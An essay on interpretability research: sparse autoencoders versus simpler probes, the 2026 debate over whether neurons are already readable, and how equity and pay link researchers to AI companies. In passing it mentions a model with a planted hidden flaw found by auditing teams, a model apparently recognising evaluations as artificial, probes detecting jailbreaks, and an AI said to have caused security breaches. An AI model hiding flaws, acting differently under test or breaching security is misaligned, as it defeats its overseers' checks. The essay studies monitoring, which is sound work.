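Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a tiny language model with one layer of 512 neurons. The SAE produced more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater scored how well individual neurons and features could be explained, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature 12. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic suggested that the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science.

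In May 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Their largest SAE had 34 million features. Some seemed relevant to safety, such as features for deception, flattery and flaws in code.

They also described serious limits. The SAEs covered only one layer, and about two-thirds of the features in the largest one never became active. The researchers had no direct measure of whether an SAE was right. They trained it to minimise

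(error in rebuilding x) + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …),

where the fs are the strengths of the features and λ sets how heavily the training penalises using many of them. A low total shows that the SAE compresses the model's activity well, which is not the same as finding the concepts the model uses. Anthropic added that finding every feature this way would take far more computing power than training the model had. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, recalls two further admissions. Mapping the features did not explain all of the model's calculations, and it did not in itself make the model safer.

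Two days after publishing the paper, Anthropic opened "Golden Gate Claude", the version steered with the bridge feature, to the public for about 24 hours. The demonstration supported the feature's label, but it was not evidence that SAEs were the best way to control a model, since anyone can get Claude to talk about the bridge by asking.

### How the claims grew in the retelling

Most of the press was fairly careful. Kevin Roose's New York Times headline was "A.I.'s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious". Commentators were often bolder, sometimes as a joke. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* introduced the 2023 paper by writing that Anthropic "claims to have gazed inside an AI and seen its soul", then patiently explained superposition. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, a podcast episode with Goodfire's founders,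 described SAEs as a powerful tool that people were already starting to use to monitor models.

The worst exaggeration came from an investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told a House of Lords inquiry into large language models that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black box problem. No interpretability team had claimed this. The firm invests in AI companies and was arguing against regulation, so it had a commercial reason to exaggerate other people's research. Cautious papers can contribute to false public claims in this way without the researchers' involvement.

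### Casper's criticism

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, criticised *Scaling Monosemanticity* on the day it appeared. About two weeks earlier, he had published ten predictions, with probabilities, of what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do. The paper did only the three things he had considered most likely, such as showing examples of convincing features and editing the model by hand. Most of the other seven required SAEs to compete with established methods on a practical task. Casper praised the experiments but wrote that he was beginning to suspect "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look safe without making its products safer.

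Casper was right that Anthropic had shown sparse autoencoders could do interesting things, but not that they did anything useful better than a method that needed fewer resources. His evidence about motive was much weaker. The probabilities he gave the seven harder tasks added up to about one, so he had expected roughly one success and saw none. That is a small shortfall, and scientists with no product to sell also publish demonstrations before comparing their methods with alternatives.

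Anthropic's announcement had already partly answered Casper by acknowledging that the company still had to show its safety features could improve safety. Anthropic answered more fully in March 2025, when it published the experiment in which four teams looked for a hidden flaw in a model. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the flaw. Some of them used an SAE. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. The SAE work was the kind of practical use Casper wanted, although the successful teams had other advantages, such as access to the training data.

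### Early doubts from the companies themselves

Companies published some of the first measurements of the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In June 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which described an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, which meant the reconstruction lost a lot of the information GPT-4 uses.

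That October, Anthropic tested whether steering with SAE features could reduce a model's social biases. Moderate steering changed the model's answers without much damage to its general ability. But features sometimes affected biases other than the one in their label. For example, a feature that seemed to represent awareness of gender bias also changed answers about age. More encouragingly, Anthropic reported the same month that classifiers built on SAE features could match and sometimes beat those built on raw activations at spotting dangerous questions about biology.

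None of this settled whether SAEs were worth the effort, because nobody had yet compared them with simple alternatives on a large and varied set of tasks. In January and February 2025, three academic groups either made that comparison or tested the scores used to judge SAEs.

### The academic checks

Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford built *AxBench* (2025), a set of tests covering 500 concepts. They applied it to SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on its open-weight Gemma 2 models and released publicly. In the detection test, a method had to tell texts containing a concept from texts without it. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, a language model rated whether each answer expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. These ratings combine into a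 score between 0 and 2, and an answer that fails completely on any of them gets 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words (prompting) | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| ReFT-r1, the Stanford group's own method | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. The other trained methods learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE's features came from a catalogue with automatically written labels, some of them probably wrong. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best feature, the SAE's detection score rose to about 0.92, but its steering didn't improve. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov later found, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), that discarding features with little effect on the model's output made SAE steering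 two to three times as effective, which brought it close to some of the trained methods. The Stanford researchers were also testing a method of their own, so they had a professional interest in the result, though apparently no financial one.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied probes that answer yes-or-no questions about a text. They assembled 113 datasets and made the task difficult by supplying few examples, making one answer rare, mislabelling some examples, or testing the probe on a different kind of text. They expected SAEs to help here because a probe that starts from meaningful concepts has less to learn.

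For each dataset, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and they tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final results. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement. Several apparent successes for SAEs also disappeared when the group built a better baseline. One resembled Anthropic's favourable result on classifiers, in which the SAE probe combined information from many words. Once the ordinary probe could do the same, the SAE probe lost most of its advantage.

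The work was led from MIT, but two of its five authors, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, worked at Google DeepMind. This outside check on Anthropic's claims was therefore not fully independent of the AI industry.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol replaced the trained parameters of language models from the open Pythia family with random numbers, then trained SAEs on the results. A random model has learned nothing, so its features cannot be concepts it learned. Yet the features scored about as well on a standard automatic test of interpretability as those from the trained models.

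The likely reason is that even a random model responds differently to different words. An SAE can recover a feature for the word "bridge" from those responses, and the feature will look meaningful although its meaning comes from the text. A high interpretability score is therefore not enough to show that a model learned a feature, and papers relying on such scores should have included a random model for comparison. This does not prove that features from trained models are illusory, and those features can be more abstract.

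### Google DeepMind's negative results

On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published some of the most damaging evidence against sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They tested whether SAEs could help detect users with harmful intentions, a task for which a simple probe is the obvious alternative. They trained both on the same examples and tested them on new ones, including jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

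The simple probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A probe restricted to a single SAE feature did badly. One allowed about two dozen features learned the training examples but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, which are the cases that matter in practice. The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too few conversations, so it trained new ones on chat data, but this closed only about half of the gap.

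The team announced that it would give fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority, but suggested that they could still help researchers explore a model or find problems in a dataset. It made this decision after putting substantial work into SAEs, including releasing hundreds of them with more than 30 million features in 2024. Those releases made the Stanford and MIT tests possible.

The expectation that features would beat simpler tools failed about 15 months after Anthropic's first paper and eight months after its second. Most of the evidence against it came from universities, though Google DeepMind supplied the material they studied and later some of the strongest evidence. None of these groups could test Claude, and Anthropic's specific findings about Claude 3 Sonnet still stand.

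### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

Researchers still use SAEs, but they expect less of them. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper from Berkeley and Cornell that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts but poor for acting on known ones. Most of the evidence fits this view. The failures above involved known concepts such as harmful intent, while the teams looking for a hidden flaw did not know what they would find.

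Company practice has moved the same way. Anthropic used SAE features in its 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to study whether the model recognised tests as artificial. But in its 2026 study of emotion concepts, the company found the main patterns by averaging activations, a method close to the simple one that did well in *AxBench*. Google DeepMind released a new set of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, nine months after lowering their priority.

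Goodfire had the most direct commercial interest, because its first product was built on SAE features. Sequoia Capital's page for an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, credits him with "breakthrough results in resolving superposition" through SAEs. Later statements by Goodfire's staff are more modest. In the interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, two of them discussed why SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. Goodfire's filter for Rakuten detects personal information, and Goodfire lists it among its publications as a use of SAE probes. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the company's technology chief, Dan Balsam, now predicts that no single tool will win and expects different methods to suit different parts of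 a model.

Researchers had also begun to question the original reason for using SAEs. In November 2025, the non-profit Transluce released *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues. It found that tracing how a language model reaches an answer could work as well with ordinary neurons as with SAE features, with no more units in the explanation. Arora and Wu had also led *AxBench*. The paper came out nearly a year before Goodfire brought wide attention back to neurons.

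### Cammarata rereads his own evidence

Goodfire published Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. Cammarata argues that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in modern models are readable with good tools. He calls the essay a "working hypothesis".

He starts with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Looking again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, he realised that the neuron might be detecting a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

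These extra examples matter because any two pictures have something in common. The V-shape explanation is convincing only if it predicts which new images will activate the neuron. Cammarata's examples suggest that it does, but the test would be stronger if the predictions came from people who had not seen the neuron's responses.

He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition. In this account, a neuron starts with one meaning and develops related ones during training. In his example, a neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron was responding to unrelated things. Mowshowitz quotes another example, a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of computer code and to some Bengali text. Once decoded and translated, the code and the Bengali also turned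 out to contain "pr" words.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern design improvements. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret, whereas his original team had found almost none that were. He attributes the early confusion mainly to the old design and poor tools.

Other research on image models supports Cammarata only in part. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that SAEs could split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into simpler features and reveal curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image model, the main patterns across many neurons gave more complete explanations than individual neurons and were easier for people to interpret. Cammarata could answer that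 AlexNet's design is also old, but his main example is InceptionV1, and he claims that even the original version was not really tangled.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

The most widely repeated figures were about language models. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The essay's figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and count each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. According to the essay, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand 2–4%.

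| | 2023 study | 2026 recheck | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neurons | Random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| Standard | An automatic explanation predicts the neuron's activity well | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that qualified | 1.7% | About 70% | Roughly 90% |

The comparison changes the model, the unit and the standard together. The GPT-2 XL recheck reported by Hindustan Times does hold the model constant. With a sample of 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% result is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the rise from 1.7%. But the standard changed along with the tools. In 2023, a neuron failed if the software explained it badly, even if a good explanation existed. In 2026, a neuron passed if its responses seemed to have one main meaning, which depends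 more on the judge's opinion.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. If 90% of poles have one main meaning and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles will have one main meaning in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Those two meanings may also differ, so the share of neurons with a single meaning could be even lower.

Cammarata says much of this himself. In a footnote, he explains that the number, the most quoted in the essay, depends on how weak an activation he counts and on what he regards as "one thing". He didn't think a single score was very important and had taken it out of a draft, but early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

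### Praise from OpenAI and doubts from specialists

Some of the strongest praise came from OpenAI employees. Dean Ball wrote that the day of the essay's publication might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". A colleague who posts as roon thought people might remember the publication as a major moment in scientific history, and said Cammarata had told him about the work beforehand. A few days later, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Ball warned that Cammarata "may well not be right".

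OpenAI had reasons to view Cammarata's work favorably. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Nothing suggests that Ball or roon wrote to help those talks, or even knew about them. Cammarata also used to work at OpenAI, and people tend to be generous about a friend's discovery.

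Interpretability specialists were less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher, Evžen Wybitul, who joked that half of his social media feed was OpenAI staff from outside the field celebrating a second coming, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling the essay fine. Gao had led OpenAI's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, so he knew the subject well, but Wybitul's remark doesn't include Gao's reasons.

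Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought that the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. In Hindustan Times, he raised the deeper problem that even if researchers understand part of what each neuron does, they cannot easily guarantee that they have understood everything. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might help form a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. Nanda works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his team's negative results on SAEs make it hard to accuse him of defending the old method.

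### A revision, a technical paper and the first outside tests

The essay changed within 15 days. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October made clear that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the underlying feature they share. This is a concession to critics who thought Cammarata had explained the cats and cars away, but it leaves his main argument intact.

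The technical paper he had promised appeared on 10 November, 26 days after the essay. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each word to only a few of them.

When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test, because even a vague description of a neuron that responds to Colorado would rarely match a random passage. A more demanding test replaced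 a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This recovered 73% of the performance that the model could have regained after losing the neuron.

The paper's summary is more qualified than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues claim that a majority of neurons have a single role, or one role that matters far more than the others, but they concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

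Researchers connected with Anthropic, which had popularized SAEs, soon gave partial support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not confirm the 90% figure, because it measures something else. For example, one of their neurons has a single output, the name John, but adds it in two quite different contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel.

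Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared selected neurons with simpler tools, aிa comparison that was not made for SAEs for more than a year. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Shone did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published it less than six weeks after Cammarata's essay.

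On 28 November, a new pseudonymous group, Inneratom-ai, published a more critical check. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each word or word fragment to stay within Goodfire's 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000, so a person trying to explain one prediction would have far more neurons to examine.

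The group also found that Goodfire's measurement had left out one expert that is always switched on. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with the 7.8% in its paper. The group reduced this to 12% by ranking all the neurons together. Neither figure measures whether the neurons are readable. Inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim, the essay's best-known number. Until somebody publishes such a study, the evidence for that claim is the essay author's own preliminary audits.

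### Commercial interest, enthusiasm or amplification?

Commercial interest is the obvious possible explanation in both cases, since each claim made the employer look more valuable. The companies also had the means to spread their claims. A university group, for example, could not have given the public access to a modified Claude for a day.

But enthusiasm explains more of what the researchers wrote than commercial interest does. In September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's first paper, a small group of mostly independent researchers led by Hoagy Cunningham published similar results on SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They were also optimistic, though they had no product to promote. Many academics then took up SAEs. Cammarata was correcting a mistake he had helped to make, and scientists who have just found a simple answer to an old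 puzzle often overestimate how much it solves. His critics may also have gone too far. *LLMs are not already clean* is titled as a refutation, but it counts neurons without checking whether anyone can interpret them.

Both companies also published caveats, which commercial motives alone don't easily explain. But the researchers' own summaries sometimes gave those caveats little weight. Cammarata's essay calls its most optimistic conclusion "highly speculative", yet he himself, not someone amplifying his work, predicted on X that researchers would solve ambitious interpretability by the time it was most needed, "and possibly quite soon" (the post is reproduced in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*).

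Most of the plainly false versions came from people amplifying the companies' claims. In China, 高 (2026) ran the headline *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, which says that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. In Cammarata's essay, that figure applies to one layer of a retrained image model. Not Boring told its readers that AI was now "way less likely to kill us all". A Romanian news report, Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*, repeated a commentator's view that it would be hard to overstate the discovery's importance. None of these writers worked for Goodfire, but the company benefited from the attention.

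The two cases cannot show how much commercial interest added to the enthusiasm, because the same people had both. How a company treats unwelcome results would be better evidence. Google DeepMind published its negative results on SAEs, but it was not selling SAEs. Goodfire undercut its earlier work on SAEs when it had a more exciting claim to replace it. A harder test would be if independent raters found that only half of the neuron poles had one main job while Goodfire's customers were paying for tools built on the assumption that 90% did.

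## How do pay, equity and recruitment tie researchers to companies?

Goodfire's researchers probably own part of the company, because venture-backed start-ups usually pay staff partly in equity. Their shares become more valuable if customers and potential buyers believe the findings they publish about neurons, and may lose value if outsiders refute those findings. Researchers deciding how strongly to word a conclusion can therefore have a financial stake in how readers receive it.

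### What a small holding can be worth

Suppose a researcher owns 0.2% of Goodfire. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $1.25 billion, the stake is worth $2.5 million. If someone buys Goodfire for $5 billion, the stake is worth $10 million. That price is plausible. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their own AI had caused security breaches.

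The researcher would receive less than $10 million. If Goodfire first issued new shares amounting to a tenth of the enlarged company, the 0.2% stake would shrink to 0.18%, worth $9 million before tax. Investors may also be paid first, because venture firms usually buy preferred shares, which let them recover their investment before ordinary shareholders get anything. Goodfire has raised $207 million, so if all its investors have this right and the company sells for $200 million, its staff could get nothing.

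Anthropic's employees have far more money at stake in total. *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report carried by VCCircle, puts the paper gains on Anthropic's stock options at $119 billion on 30 September 2026. The options give their holders the right to buy shares at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91, and the company sold shares to the public at $83 in November. Divided equally among the 5,300 people then on staff, the $119 billion would come to about $22 million each, but the real distribution is very unequal, and former employees hold some of the options. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested equity, a figure Reuters could not verify.

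A single interpretability paper probably matters less to an Anthropic researcher's wealth than to a Goodfire researcher's. Someone with $10 million of Anthropic shares would gain $10,000 from a paper that raised the company's value by 0.1%, or about $1.5 billion, and few papers on a model's internals could have that much effect. At Goodfire, one striking result could help decide whether a $5 billion sale goes ahead. The incentive at Anthropic is more likely to matter for the rare finding that affects the whole business, such as evidence that a new model is too dangerous to release.

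### Vesting and share sales

Employees earn most equity gradually, on a vesting schedule. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives a typical example from Anthropic's prospectus. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024. A quarter vested after a year and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that most of these vest over four years and could not vest until the registration for the stock market listing took effect. Until November 2026, employees with these units therefore had a direct interest in the listing going ahead.

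Vesting makes leaving expensive and gives employees a reason to avoid disputes that might get them fired, so it doesn't weaken the conflict of interest. Employees can usually keep vested shares when they leave, so a former employee who comments on the company may still own part of it.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had worked there for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any stock vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than interpretability.

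Giving up the equity makes Coxon's warning more credible, but he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and a competitor of Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so he probably wasn't trying to promote OpenAI's shares. His case shows that unvested equity does not silence everyone, but nobody can count the employees who had similar worries and stayed quiet until their shares vested.

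Selling shares weakens the incentive in proportion to how much the employee sells. Anthropic let staff sell some shares long before the listing. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 the company offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, with a limit of $2 million each. In February 2026 it arranged for outside investors to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from people with at least a year's service, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. That sale closed in April at $25.91 a share and came to about $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

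Anyone who sold $1 million of shares in April gave up shares that were worth $3.2 million at the November offer price. This helps explain why employees keep more shares than a financial adviser might recommend. A researcher who believes in the company has both a financial and a personal reason to keep them.

Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% once the company publishes its 2026 results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes an unusual rule for later sales. Most employees will have to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will then have to wait at least 60 days. A researcher who finds a serious fault in a model therefore can't quickly sell before the public learns of it. But the rule also makes the researcher hold the shares for longer, which gives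 them a reason to hope the fault is minor.

### Why a promise to donate may not remove the incentive

Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Chris Olah, have promised to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price, that share is worth $112 billion, which implies a combined holding of $140 billion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that they can withdraw the promise. If they all keep it and own equal amounts, each would still have about $4 billion of a $20 billion stake.

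At least 50 current and former staff, including Coxon, have promised to give at least 10% of their income to charity, according to *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Takvim. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a separate scheme in which the company matches donations of equity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that the company gives three shares for every one donated by longer-serving employees and matches newer staff one for one.

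A donation pledge reduces the money an employee can expect to keep, but matching can increase the total that depends on the share price. Suppose a long-serving researcher has $10 million in shares and pledges half to a charity, and Anthropic adds $15 million in shares, so the charity is due $20 million. A 10% fall in the share price would have cost the researcher $1 million before the pledge. Now it costs the researcher $500,000 and the charity $2 million. A researcher who cares about the charity as much as their own bank balance therefore has more reason than before to want a high share price.

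Pledging also gives employees some voting power inside the company. Anthropic created a class of employee shares that pays nothing but lets them vote on certain limited matters, and Mowshowitz notes that employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to what they pledge.

A completed gift of shares reduces a conflict of interest more than a pledge does, particularly if the recipient sells the shares. Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Most Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. After that, some of their money will probably go to AI safety groups, which may then depend on Anthropic's employees for funding while examining Anthropic's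 models.

### How company pay compares with university pay

Even without equity, a company can pay an interpretability researcher several times what a university pays. The figures below come from American job advertisements, fellowship rules and surveys, and exclude equity and benefits.

| Position | Date | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student on a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship | 2025 | $37,000 a year |
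| New postdoctoral researcher on the National Institutes of Health scale | 2025 | $62,232 a year |
| New assistant professor of computer science | Early 2020s | Roughly $110,000–$140,000 for nine months |
| Administrative business partner at Anthropic | 2024 | $140,000–$190,000 a year |
| Participant in the Anthropic Fellows Program | 2026 | $3,850 a week |
| Interpretability researcher at Anthropic | 2025 | $315,000–$560,000 a year |

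The professors' range is approximate and based on the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey. Many professors earn more through summer grants and consulting. The health institutes set their scale for biomedical researchers, but many universities use it as a guide in other fields. The administrative job, which VCCircle describes as managing calendars and handling expenses, also came with equity, which probably made someone who took the job in 2024 much richer than the professors whose papers Anthropic's researchers cite.

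Equity widens the gap at the frontier developers. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A smaller, specialist company such as Goodfire can compete by offering a larger percentage stake. If the illustrative 0.2% stake vested over four years, it would add $625,000 a year at Goodfire's February 2026 valuation, but the researcher could not spend any of it until a sale or listing.

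The largest offers have gone to people who build more capable models. Meta reportedly offered one researcher from Apple more than $200 million in 2025. Amodei refused to match such offers and said that Meta was "trying to buy something that can't be bought", meaning commitment to a company's mission. Entrepreneur's *Here's Why Anthropic Refuses to Offer 9-Figure Pay Like Meta* reports that Anthropic assigns each employee a level, does not negotiate the level, and pays according to it.

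Fixed pay levels help protect research by making it harder for a manager to reward one convenient result with a large raise, but promotion still depends on somebody's opinion of the work. The mission can also tie people to a company more tightly than pay does, since an employee who turned down a fortune to stay at Anthropic has given up a lot for the belief that it is doing good.

### Fellowships, internships and professors on leave

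Many interpretability researchers work with a company's staff before they have a permanent job anywhere. MATS, a non-profit mentoring scheme, pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for about three months. The Anthropic Fellows Program offers several months of paid research with mentors from the company. Neither requires a doctorate, so both let people enter the field without going through a university department.

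| Route | Who pays | Who picks the project | Where people go afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | The non-profit, mostly from philanthropic grants | The participant and a mentor, who may work at a company | In a 2024 alumni survey, 78% worked on AI alignment or control and 1.4% on AI capabilities |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | Fellows, largely from ideas that Anthropic's mentors propose | More than 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full time |
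| Company internship | The company | Usually the host team | Usually back to university, sometimes with a job offer; companies rarely publish figures |
| Joint appointment | Both employers | The professor, within both employers' rules | They hold both jobs at once |
| Professor's leave | Usually the company | Usually the company's team | Back to the university, or into a permanent company job |

MATS is indirectly connected to Anthropic through its largest funder to date, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which Moskovitz and Tuna founded. Its mentors are probably a stronger influence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has supervised dozens of newcomers through MATS, and they learn the methods he thinks are worth using. This may be one way that industry influences which methods researchers use, although Nanda has also taught his students to distrust methods he once promoted.

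The alumni survey suggests that few MATS participants go on to make AI more capable. But fewer than half of alumni responded, and those who had left AI safety were probably less likely to reply. Respondents also classified their own work, and a safety researcher at a frontier developer may contribute to its products.

Anthropic's figure of more than 40% means that its fellowship works partly as a long job interview. A fellow who hopes for an offer has a reason to please a mentor who works for the company. But fellows mainly use open-weight models and public tools, so outsiders can repeat much of their work. The work Shone did on neurons as an Anthropic fellow partly supported Goodfire, so Anthropic evidently did not require its fellows to defend sparse autoencoders.

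Joint appointments last longer and can be harder for readers to notice. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who both study how to make models understandable, joined Harvard's faculty while keeping positions at Google. A paper that listed only the Harvard affiliation of someone in their position would omit the tie to Google. In 2018 Facebook proposed that more professors split their time this way. The computer scientists Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros argued in reply, in an essay called *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*, that a professor who spends most of the week at a company has too little time for students and cannot be a disinterested critic of the industry. Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who also taught at New York University, answered that such arrangements let universities keep researchers who would otherwise leave altogether.

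Professors who take leave to work at an AI company may return to their university or stay at the company. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto led a team at Anthropic during an extended sabbatical, then returned to Toronto and wrote about how AI could gradually take power from people even if no system rebelled. Samuel Bowman took leave from New York University and became a leader of Anthropic's alignment research. Professors can more easily resign from a company on principle if their university keeps their posts open.

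### Is interpretability a training course for AI engineers?

Some people in AI safety think companies support interpretability largely because it trains useful engineers. To study a model's activations, a newcomer has to load large models, write efficient code, run many experiments and find out why they fail. A company can use all of these skills to improve its products. Managers also know how to judge this work, so an intern who does it well is easy to hire and could later move to a product team.

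The claim combines two possibilities that need different evidence. Companies may fund interpretability to train staff, and young researchers may choose it because it will give them good career options, whatever the companies' reasons for funding it.

Critics doubt that companies fund interpretability research to recruit people who will later work on making models more capable. They argue that a firm that wants more engineers can hire them or train them on its products directly, without paying for years of interpretability research. They also doubt that anyone at Google DeepMind approves interpretability hires in the hope that they will switch. Some concede that the prospect of such moves might help a safety team get its junior positions approved.

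The point about young researchers is more plausible, although the causation could run the other way. People who already enjoy machine learning engineering may pick interpretability because it is the part of AI safety that uses those skills most. Comparing the jobs of interpretability graduates five years later with those of graduates from less technical safety programmes would help only if the two groups started with similar skills and interests.

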